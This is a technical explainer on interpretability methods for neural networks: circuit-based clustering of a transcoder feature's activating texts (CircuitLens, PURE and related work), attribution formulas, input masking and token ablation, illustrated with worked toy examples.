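# Clustering transformer features by their circuits and masking inputs to interpret them

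## Why a feature's activations can hide what it responds to

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work concerns features. A feature is a unit of the model's internal representation, such as a neuron or a direction found by a learning algorithm, that is active on some inputs and not on others. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly it is present at a given point in the text.

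Researchers usually explain a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. This often fails because the word on which a feature is active may not be the word that made it active. Circuit-based clustering and input masking try to fix this by tracing each activation back through the model. Clustering then groups the texts in which the same internal parts contributed to the activation, and masking hides the words that did not contribute. The main example for language models is CircuitLens, a method from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues' *Circuit Insights* (2025).

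### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at one token's position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Its value at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers added. This sum can be separated into its terms, which makes it possible to trace what each earlier layer contributed.

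Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then uses those weights to copy transformed information from their residual streams into the current position. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a head at the second "Aunt" can fetch "Sally" from the earlier passage, so the model can predict it as the next word (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

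The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a larger set of numbers, the activations of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the residual stream. A neuron at the word "the" receives only the residual stream at "the", but by the middle of the model, that vector holds information that attention heads have brought in from anywhere earlier in the text.

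### From neurons to transcoder features

Neurons, the obvious units to explain, can be hard to interpret because some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Newer models have such neurons too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) maps the strongest activations of one neuron in Google's Gemma 3 4B and shows separate clumps for "red", "transparent", "visibility" and "redirect", among others.

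The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy model with one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. The model's prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations, even though no directions overlap.

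A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature. It has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a model with 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. One team member then scored neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. He scored features one band of activation strength at a time, and their median score was 12. Scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

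CircuitLens uses transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, using a wide and mostly inactive set of features as an SAE does. It can therefore replace the layer, whereas an SAE only re-describes a vector at one place in the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) rated 50 random features of each kind blind and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Since the two kinds were interpretable about as often, the reason to prefer transcoders is their use in tracing circuits.

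Suppose an early feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream with its encoder vector. The early feature's direct contribution to the later one is its activation times the dot product of the two vectors. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. SAE features on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed connection, because the path between them runs through the layer's neurons, whose response to a small change in one feature depends on the rest of the input.

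Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature drives some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname is present. The fixed term is the same on every input, so it bears on how the features relate across texts. It can be informative even without any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vocabulary items whose vectors lined up best with the encoder included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

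The evidence on how far to trust a transcoder is mixed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that the true components of its MLP layers are known. In that model, the transcoder's vectors matched those components about 53% better than the SAE's did. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, found that across 13 open-source transcoders, a large share of the features active in late layers are near-copies of single neurons. Most of the other features did not reappear when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start; in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 did. Because a transcoder is a substitute for part of the original model, a route traced through it describes that model only as far as the transcoder computes things the same way.

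### The usual pipeline

Nobody can read all these features by hand. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, have 163,840 features each, and there is one for every layer. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to another model, and most later pipelines follow their recipe:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the feature's activation at every token.
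2. Keep the texts with the highest activations, and show which tokens the feature was active on.
3. Give these texts to an explainer model, a language model that writes a short description of what the active tokens have in common.

A further model usually tests the description by trying to predict from it where the feature will fire.

Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions. A little over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports high error rates even for the most confident descriptions. More importantly here, OpenAI noted that the method did not try to explain the mechanism behind a neuron's behaviour, so a high-scoring description could reflect a mere correlation and fail on unfamiliar text.

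Later pipelines differ in which texts they show and how much of each. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the explainer receives up to ten top texts, with 50 tokens before the strongest activation and 20 after it. The pipeline in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds five examples from each quarter of the activation range and shows up to 32 preceding tokens. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the explainer receives five tokens on either side.

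Sampling from the whole range of activations is a real improvement. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their top examples, and that their other meanings appear at lower activations. But with better-chosen texts, the explainer still sees a highlighted token and has to guess why it is highlighted.

### When the marked token is not the cause

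A hypothetical feature might be active on "the" whenever a musical instrument has been mentioned earlier, as in the invented sentence "A violin arrived from Odessa last week, and nobody had dared to open the case." The feature would help the model predict the next word, since "case", "bow" and "strings" are more likely after such a "the". An attention head at "the" reads information from the residual stream at "violin" and writes it into the residual stream at "the", where the feature's encoder vector responds to it. The feature is inactive at "violin" itself, and it would also be inactive at "the" if "violin" were replaced with "parcel".

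The pipeline marks "the". With five tokens on each side, the explainer gets "nobody had dared to open the case" with "the" highlighted. It could reasonably answer that the feature detects definite articles, or perhaps things being opened. Both answers are wrong because the feature responds to the violin, which is outside the excerpt. A longer excerpt includes the violin along with Odessa, last week and the daring, so the explainer has to work out from several such texts which of the unmarked words mattered. If the feature is also polysemantic, the texts may share no such word. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that the result is often a description like "variety of words on variety of topics."

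Real features come close to this. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. A broad one fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of words like "denominator". A narrower one, from a larger SAE, fires on "the" in machine learning texts and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". These features all look the same if only the token they fire on is considered. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines a feature that an automated pipeline had labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. The feature fires mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", and does not fire on "coffee" alone.

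*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how common this problem is. Three experts sorted 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B by how well automatic descriptions fitted them. They classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained. They put only 1.5 to 4.5% in a class called Missed Context, where the texts that activate a feature share a topic, domain or tone that the descriptions leave out. Most of the failures, 43 to 46% of all features, went into a class called Noisy Activation, where the texts show no coherent pattern.

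Two limitations weaken the apparent conclusion that missed context is a minor problem and that the trouble lies mostly in the features themselves. Each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier with poor accuracy on individual features extended those judgments to the rest. The more serious limitation is the definition of noise. The experts saw texts with the active tokens marked, along with the descriptions and their scores, but nothing that traced an activation to its source. A feature with a regular cause in an unmarked word could therefore look like noise to them. Some of the 43 to 46% may be such features, and Kim and colleagues' categories cannot separate them from the truly incoherent ones.

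### Attribution, circuits and clusters

Finding the unmarked word requires attribution, which scores how much one component or token contributed to an activation or an output on a given input. For the violin feature, this means scoring every earlier feature active at "the" and every pairing of an attention head with an earlier token. If the scores are accurate, some head paired with "violin" will rank near the top. Each score is a simple product of the kind described above for transcoders.

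Dunefsky and colleagues then apply the same procedure to the strongest contributors, and to their contributors in turn, working back through the layers and keeping only the largest contributions at each step. The remaining upstream components and the connections between them form the circuit that produces the activation. An attribution graph shows such a circuit for one prompt, with features as nodes and attributions as links. These calculations all use a single run of the model. Token ablation, a separate test, would delete "violin" and run the model again.

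Attributions also give a new way to sort texts. A clustering algorithm measures how similar items are and applies a rule to group them. The choice of measure can completely change the groups. Suppose the violin feature also fires on something unrelated, the word "the" in newspaper names, so that a concert review mentioning "the Guardian" activates it. A measure based on meaning would probably put the review with the violin sentence, since both are about music. A measure based on upstream contributors would put it with other texts that name newspapers, because the same parts of the model made the feature fire.

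Papers in this area cluster different kinds of item, and the word "clustering" alone does not tell a reader which.

| Items being sorted | What stays fixed | What a group stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate one feature | The feature | Texts in which similar upstream parts made it fire |
| Features in one attribution graph | The prompt | Features with a similar role, treated as a single node (a supernode) |
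| Prompts of one task | The task | Prompts that the model may be handling by the same mechanism |

CircuitLens clusters texts that activate a single feature. It takes a sample of these texts, lists the upstream contributors for each one, and groups texts whose lists overlap. The explainer model describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions into one for the feature. Many of the contributors are themselves features, but CircuitLens uses them only to compare texts, so a feature with four clusters is still one feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues leave the automated clustering of features to future work.

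## Splitting image neurons by the circuits beneath them

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin first tried circuit-based clustering on image models. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used it to split polysemantic neurons in photograph classifiers. Two of them, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, later worked on CircuitLens, which was developed at the same institute.

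Polysemanticity is easier to see in an image model than in a language model, because you can lay a neuron's top photographs side by side. Dreyer and colleagues show one neuron that responds to orcas and printed letters, and another that responds to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Their networks are ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. A neuron here is one such detector, and its top photographs are those where it reaches the highest values anywhere in the image.

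### Clustering by activations

A year earlier, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, had split neurons without looking at circuits. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron, recorded the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the same layer for each image, and clustered these activations. For neuron 35 of the image classifier Inception V3, this separated apples from sports scenes. Eight people then looked at sets of images that each contained one image from another group, and they identified it every time.

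Dreyer and colleagues object that a layer's activations depend on everything in the picture. If one image shows an apple on a kitchen table and another shows an apple on a tree, other neurons in the layer respond to the table and the leaves. The layer's activations for the two images can therefore be far apart even if neuron 35 fired for the same reason in both.

### Virtual neurons

PURE rests on the hypothesis that neurons are polysemantic because several circuits share them. Dreyer and colleagues show a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. If they are right, a dog circuit and a maze circuit both run through it, each reaching it through different neurons in the layer below. Looking at that lower layer should then reveal which circuit was active on a given image.

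Like O'Mahony and colleagues, they start from the neuron's 100 most activating images. For each image they compute an attribution for every neuron in the layer below:

$$R_i = A_i \cdot \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

$A_k$ is the activation of the neuron to be split, and $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below. The derivative measures how fast $A_k$ changes with $A_i$. A lower neuron therefore scores high only if it is active and the upper neuron is sensitive to it. Like the transcoder attributions described earlier, this score multiplies an activation by the strength of a connection, but here that strength can vary from image to image. The product is a simple version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Samek helped develop in 2015 and which passes a score back through a network one layer at a time.

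Each image now has a vector of attributions, and k-means sorts these vectors into k groups, where the user chooses k. The algorithm places k points among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The final points are called centroids. Dreyer and colleagues treat each centroid as a "virtual neuron" that stands for one of the circuits, without changing the network itself. They assign a new image to a virtual neuron by computing its attribution vector and picking the nearest centroid.

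Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron depends on only two neurons in the layer below, one for fur and one for parallel lines, and adds three times the fur activation to twice the line activation. Its derivatives with respect to those activations are then 3 and 2.

| Image | Fur activation | Line activation | Upper neuron's activation | Attributions (fur, lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 2.0 | 0.2 | 6.4 | (6.0, 0.4) |
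| Terrier | 1.8 | 0.5 | 6.4 | (5.4, 1.0) |
| Hedge maze | 0.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 | (0.6, 5.8) |
| Printed maze | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | (0.0, 6.4) |

The upper neuron has the same activation on all four images, but the attributions separate the dogs from the mazes. With k = 2, k-means groups the dogs around the centroid (5.7, 0.7) and the mazes around (0.3, 6.1). A photograph of a spaniel behind a fence, with a fur activation of 1.5 and a line activation of 0.8, would have attributions of (4.5, 1.6). That is 1.5 from the dog centroid and 6.2 from the maze centroid, so the photograph would join the dog group despite the fence.

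The problem with raw activations is that they include lower neurons with no effect on the upper one. Suppose the example had a third lower neuron that responds to boats and has no connection to the upper neuron, and the poodle were on a boat, giving the boat neuron an activation of 4.0. The terrier's lower-layer activations would then be 4.0 away from the poodle's and only 3.2 away from the printed maze's. Its attributions would still be 0.8 away from the poodle's and 7.6 away from the maze's, because attribution multiplies the boat neuron's activation by zero.

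### Testing the split

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, three versions of a network that differ in their number of layers. All three were trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To measure whether the images in a group looked alike, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar images tend to get nearby embeddings. In a good split, embeddings should be close together within each group and far apart between groups.

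They used LRP to find the region of each image that contributed to the neuron's activation, then cropped the image to that region before giving it to CLIP. In their figures, they also darkened the parts of the crop that had not contributed, much as input masking hides irrelevant words in a text. They did not darken the crops given to CLIP because masked images might be too unlike those it was trained on.

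PURE separated the images better than activation-based clustering in all three networks and at every k from 2 to 5. It did nearly as well as a third method, which clustered the cropped images by their embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta. Dreyer and colleagues use DINOv2 as a stand-in for an ideal visual sorting. DINOv2 had the advantage of working from the crops, while PURE and the activation method used the full images.

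They also checked whether pairs of images from the same neuron that CLIP placed close together were close by each method's own measure. Attribution distances matched CLIP better than activation distances did. Neuron 1028 of ResNet-101 illustrates why. It responds to vegetation on the horizon, often a thin strip in a large picture. Some of its images also contain an aeroplane or a boat, which greatly changes the layer's activations and so increases the activation distance between images. The attributions change little because these objects did not make the neuron fire.

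CLIP is not an entirely independent check on PURE. The crops were chosen with LRP, and PURE's formula is a simple form of LRP, so much of the same background was already excluded from both sides of the comparison. This probably explains some of their agreement.

### Is it the weighting that helps?

Unlike activation-based clustering, PURE uses activations from one layer lower and weights each by how much the neuron responds to it. The argument about aeroplanes concerns only the weighting, and Dreyer and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

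Foote (2024) comes closer to isolating it in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, which studies neurons in GPT-2 small. He clustered the texts that most activated each neuron by the neuron's input vector, first unchanged and then with each entry multiplied by the neuron's weight for it. Multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. That fits the argument, but he measured each version in its own space, and rescaling a space can tighten clusters without grouping the texts any better. His evidence that the grouping improved is anecdotal.

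A newer comparison, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. It split neurons inside DINOv2 by running k-means on attributions in one version and on raw activations in another. A single concept predicted when each resulting unit would be active with an average correlation of 0.36 for the attribution-based units and 0.27 for the others. The attribution-based units also did better when three vision-language models judged them. But the raw-activation units scored higher, 79 to 53, on how similar a unit's top images are. That score compares images in the same activation space where the raw-activation method forms its clusters, so I would give it less weight than the other two. The two versions also built their units differently, so the clustering may not explain the whole gap.

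### Where PURE falls short

The user has to choose k in advance, and k-means returns that many groups whether or not they exist. In ResNet-50, splitting the images in two made the images within each group much more alike for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons. Most of the others seem to have only one meaning. Some neurons have three meanings and need more than two groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports that most of the decomposable neurons in one layer fall into two or three clusters, and very few need four or five. A small k is therefore a reasonable guess, but no single value suits every neuron. Bağcı and colleagues avoid choosing k by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out stray points. Their examples range from a neuron that stays whole to one that splits into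 eight groups.

PURE also clusters using only the attributions from the layer directly below the neuron, although the hypothesis is about whole circuits. If the fur neuron in the example also fired on carpets, images of dogs and carpets would produce the same attributions one layer down and be grouped together, even if their circuits were quite different further back. Dreyer and colleagues leave clustering on full circuits to future work.

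The hardest problem is the use of CLIP in place of human judgement. Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 is active on dog ears and toy windmills, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so a method that groups them together scores lower, although the network may well process them as the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the model processes differently. If the aim is to separate images that look different, clustering the crops with DINOv2 is enough, and PURE's circuits are unnecessary. Circuits are useful where they group images differently than appearance does, but the CLIP test counts those differences as errors.

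Not every disagreement favors PURE, though. For two other neurons, many of the top images come from a single class (lacewings for one, buckeyes for the other), and the attributions within that class are so similar that they distort the clusters.

### From virtual neurons to real ones

A more direct test of the shared-circuit hypothesis is to separate the circuits inside the network and see what each part does. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this for ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They made two copies of it, then removed the incoming connections that mattered mainly for cauliflowers from the first copy and those that mattered mainly for clocks from the second. They subtract a third copy so that the connections the first two share aren't counted twice, which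 keeps the network's output the same.

Across all the neurons they split this way, the first copy reached an average of 114% of the original activation on images of its own class, and the second reached 125%. Both averages were below zero on images of the other class. This is better evidence than tidy clusters, because it shows that the two responses depend on largely separate connections. However, it covers only favourable cases. Hesse and colleagues needed class labels to find the neurons, and they selected those whose attributions already differed strongly between two classes.

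Bağcı and colleagues use no labels. They cluster attributions much as PURE does, then divide the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's activation. The subunits averaged 65 on the 100-point score for the similarity of top images, compared with 36 for the unsplit neurons. Dividing the weights at random also gave 36, so the improvement comes from the pattern in the attributions, not just from having more units.

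They ran the same procedure on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. One Gemma neuron that responds to both web styling and conversational prose split into 24 subunits, and those they examined responded to more specific patterns. The scores were less impressive than for images, and some sparse autoencoders did better than this procedure on several tests.

CircuitLens applies the central step of PURE to transcoder features, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups to be set in advance.

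## Finding the tokens behind an activation and masking the rest

CircuitLens identifies what made a feature fire in each text before grouping the texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues score the earlier features active at the same token and the earlier tokens from which an attention head copied information. They use the token scores to choose which words to show the explainer model.

### Credit for earlier features

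The feature scores start from the transcoder product described above, an activation times a dot product. Take a target feature $i$ in layer $l$ and an earlier feature $i'$ in layer $l'$. At token $t$, the earlier feature contributes

$$a^{(l',i')}[t]\;\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l',i')}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}\bigr)$$

Here $a^{(l',i')}[t]$ is the earlier feature's activation, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(l',i')}$ its decoder vector, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}$ the target feature's encoder vector. With an activation of 2.0 and a dot product of 0.5, the contribution is 1.0.

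This formula assumes that the decoder vector reaches the later layer unchanged. But the attention heads in between also read the stream, and a head that attends from a token to itself adds a transformed copy of the vector. Normalisation steps rescale it too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore add a correction that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper on attribution graphs:

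$$a^{(l',i')}[t]\;\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l',i')}\cdot J\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}\bigr),\qquad J_{pq}=\frac{\partial z_q}{\partial x_p}$$

Let $x$ be the residual stream at token $t$ just after the earlier transcoder, and $z$ the stream just before the later one. $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of $z$ with respect to each entry of $x$. Suppose one attention head in between gives 40% of its attention to token $t$, and the copy it adds has a dot product of 0.25 with the encoder vector. The connection is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the contribution rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

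The method keeps the calculation linear by holding every attention weight and normalisation factor at its value on the current text. The corrected connection therefore varies from text to text, so it loses the plain dot product's main advantage, which is being the same for every text. This matters little for CircuitLens, which computes contributions separately for each text anyway.

More seriously, these scores credit only features, and transcoders do not reconstruct everything an MLP layer does. Ameisen and colleagues put the remainder into their graphs as "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. When they traced an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not work out where the model's refusal came from.

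### Credit for earlier tokens

For a feature like the violin one, the important score is the contribution of an earlier token $s$, through attention head $h$ in layer $l'$, to the target feature at token $t$. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the formula from Dunefsky and colleagues:

$$\text{score}^{(l',h)}\bigl(r_{\text{pre}}^{(l')}[t],\,r_{\text{pre}}^{(l')}[s]\bigr)\;\Bigl(\bigl((W_{OV}^{(l',h)})^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}\bigr)\cdot r_{\text{pre}}^{(l')}[s]\Bigr)$$

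$r_{\text{pre}}^{(l')}$ is the residual stream just before the attention heads of layer $l'$. The score is the attention weight, the share of attention that the head at $t$ gives to $s$. The matrix $W_{OV}^{(l',h)}$ transforms what the head copies. Multiplying the encoder vector by the transpose of this matrix gives the direction at $s$ that the head would turn into something the feature responds to. The dot product measures how much of that direction is present at $s$. Layer $l'$ can be the feature's own layer, because attention runs before the MLP within a layer.

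Golimblevskaia and colleagues illustrate this with feature 13598 in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, which fires on references to entities that the text has already mentioned. Here is an invented sentence for such a feature, with invented numbers: "A fox got into the barn on Tuesday night, and by morning the animal". The feature fires on "animal". Counting the comma, the text has 15 tokens. If the model has eight heads in each of layers 0 to 4, there are 40 heads and 600 pairs of a head and a token. These are four of them:

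| Head | Token | Attention weight | Projection | Contribution | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 5 | fox | 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.40 | 11.9 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | the (before "animal") | 0.35 | 3.6 | 1.26 | 6.2 |
| Layer 4, head 2 | barn | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Layer 1, head 7 | Tuesday | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

The projection is the dot product from the formula, and the contribution is the attention weight times the projection. Attention weights alone are a poor guide to what caused an activation. "Barn" gets the largest attention weight in the table, but the head copies almost nothing from it that the feature responds to.

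A contribution's z-score is how many standard deviations it is above the average of all 600. With an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20, "fox" scores (2.40 − 0.02) / 0.20 = 11.9. CircuitLens keeps the token on which the feature fired and the tokens in any pair whose z-score exceeds a cutoff. The paper does not give this cutoff, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues use 3, 4 and 4.5 for different steps and models in WeightLens, a companion method that describes features from the weights alone. Any of those would keep "fox", "the" and "animal" here.

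Selecting pairs one at a time can miss a token whose contribution is spread over several heads. If ten heads each carried 0.24 from "fox" instead of one head carrying 2.40, the total contribution from "fox" would be the same, but each pair would have a z-score of only about 1.2 and "fox" would be masked. Adding up each token's contributions before looking for outliers would avoid this. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that models do spread some attention behaviour over many heads.

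### A position is not a word

Dunefsky and colleagues give the best evidence that this kind of tracing can recover a pattern with gaps in it. They picked a random feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out what it detects without reading any of the texts. Tracing one strong activation, at token 37, led them to features for semicolons at that token, years at token 36, surnames at token 35 and an opening bracket at token 31. They guessed that the layer 8 feature fires on semicolons in citations. When they looked at the text, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", with the activation on the first semicolon.

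The same example shows a problem for masking. The token just before the year is a comma, so the surname feature was active on the comma and not on "Poeck". Earlier layers had already moved information about the name to the comma. If a head then reads the name from the comma, the formula gives the score to the comma rather than "Poeck", because it scores the whole residual stream at a position, including what earlier heads moved there.

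A person tracing the circuit can discover this by identifying the feature at that position. Dunefsky and colleagues' procedure also continues backwards from each contributor, so it can reach the surname. The masking step in CircuitLens uses only the one-step score, so its masked text could include the comma but omit the surname. The explainer model would then see the right structure but not the right word.

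### What the explainer model receives

CircuitLens replaces the tokens it drops with gap symbols. An underscore stands for one to three skipped tokens, `[...]` stands for four or more, and triple angle brackets mark the token on which the feature was most active. The fox sentence becomes:

```
_ fox [...] the <<<animal>>>
```

On its own this could suggest a feature for animals. The explainer receives several such snippets, and other invented texts for the same feature might give:

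```
[...] piano [...] the <<<instrument>>>
_ Lisbon [...] this <<<city>>>
```

The snippets have no common topic, but each has a noun followed later by "the" or "this" and a more general word for the same thing.

The explainer's instructions also push it towards such patterns. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tell it to treat the snippets as raw strings first, counting repeated words, punctuation and prefixes before considering meaning. It must then answer in one sentence of under 20 words, or with "No concept found".

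Masking here only determines what the explainer reads. The paper doesn't describe running the language model on the masked text, so it doesn't report whether "fox", "the" and "animal" would still activate the feature with everything else blanked out. WeightLens does include a similar check, in which it runs each candidate word through the model by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature.

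A similar check for CircuitLens would take little extra compute. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use 100 texts per feature and report that analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about 8 hours of GPU time. Judging by their other timings, one extra run per text would add about an hour. They could then report how much of the original activation the kept tokens preserve, and discard snippets that preserve very little.

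### Effects on the output

A feature's function also includes what it does to the text that follows. To study this, Golimblevskaia and colleagues cut the text off after the activating token, let the model write up to 15 more tokens, and score the feature's contribution to each. The score measures the effect on a token's logit, the number the model assigns to each vocabulary item before converting these numbers into probabilities:

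$$a^{(l,i)}[t]\;\bigl(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)}\cdot J_{\text{out}}\cdot u_y\bigr)$$

The feature's activation and decoder vector are defined as before. The generated token is $y$, and $u_y$ is its unembedding vector, the direction in the final residual stream that raises its logit. The Jacobian $J_{\text{out}}$ maps the residual stream just after the feature to the final residual stream, again with attention and normalisation held fixed. An activation of 4.0 and a projection of 0.5 would add 2.0 to the logit. The feature can affect later tokens only through attention heads that read from the activating token.

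If the model continued the fox sentence with "had eaten six hens" and the feature contributed only to "eaten", the explainer would receive:

```
_ fox [...] the <<<animal>>> _ eaten _
```

Features in layers 0 and 7 rarely affected the output directly, and when they did, the effect was usually on the first new token. For layer 0, checking later tokens raised the share of texts with any effect by only about 1.4%. Deeper features also acted mostly on the first new token, but some helped produce phrases several words long. Scoring the first new token adds no compute to the input analysis, but each further token requires another forward and backward pass through the model. Scoring 15 tokens adds about 12 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, which seems hard to justify for early layers.

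A feature can have a positive score without making the generated token more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula above doesn't correct for this. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does, by subtracting the average of all the unembedding vectors before computing any scores.

This matters for a feature that Dunefsky and colleagues found while studying how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The feature raised all the possible two-digit endings about equally, so the uncorrected formula would credit it with whichever year the model produced. Including the feature made the transcoder worse at the task.

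### Deleting tokens instead

Researchers could find the words responsible for an activation more directly by changing the text and running the model again. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated this method, called token ablation, in *Neuron to Graph*. They applied it to a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer, starting from the 20 texts that most activated each neuron.

Their method first shortens each text. It starts with the token on which the neuron was most active, adds the preceding tokens one at a time, and reruns the model after each addition. It stops when the activation reaches half its value in the full text. Then it replaces each remaining token in turn with a padding token, a meaningless filler, and measures how far the activation falls:

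$$\text{importance of token } k = 1-\frac{\text{activation with token } k \text{ replaced}}{\text{activation with token } k \text{ in place}}$$

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its explanation requires this form.) If replacing "fox" with a padding token cut the activation on "animal" from 4.0 to 0.8, the importance of "fox" would be 0.8. Tokens whose importance is below a threshold become "ignore" nodes, which mark the position of a token without specifying which one, much like the gap symbols in CircuitLens.

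The method also uses a second language model to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keeps those that preserve at least half the activation. It then merges all the results into a graph of the token sequences that activate the neuron. One neuron in layer 4 depended on the words "category: reptiles" and on the piece "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", at varying distances before the active token.

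These graphs can predict where a neuron will fire, so Foote and colleagues tested them on held-out texts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that are correct with the share of real firings that were predicted. The average fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A simple table of the tokens on which each neuron had fired scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers, so including context helped. Neurons in later layers needed longer contexts and responded to more abstract patterns, which a graph of exact tokens captures badly. CircuitLens leaves the step from exact tokens to abstract patterns to the explainer model.

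Ablation can show whether the activation depends on the word in the actual model, with nothing held fixed, which attribution cannot. Suppose the fox feature's activation is 4.0, of which "fox" contributes 2.4. Subtraction suggests that removing "fox" would leave 1.6. But the head that attended to "fox" must now attend somewhere else, and other heads may change too, so the real result could be 0.8 or 3.5. Subtraction also ignores the feature's threshold. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, contributions add up only to the feature's pre-activation, the value before the transcoder applies the threshold. If the threshold is 3.0, losing the 1.26 from "the" would switch the feature off.

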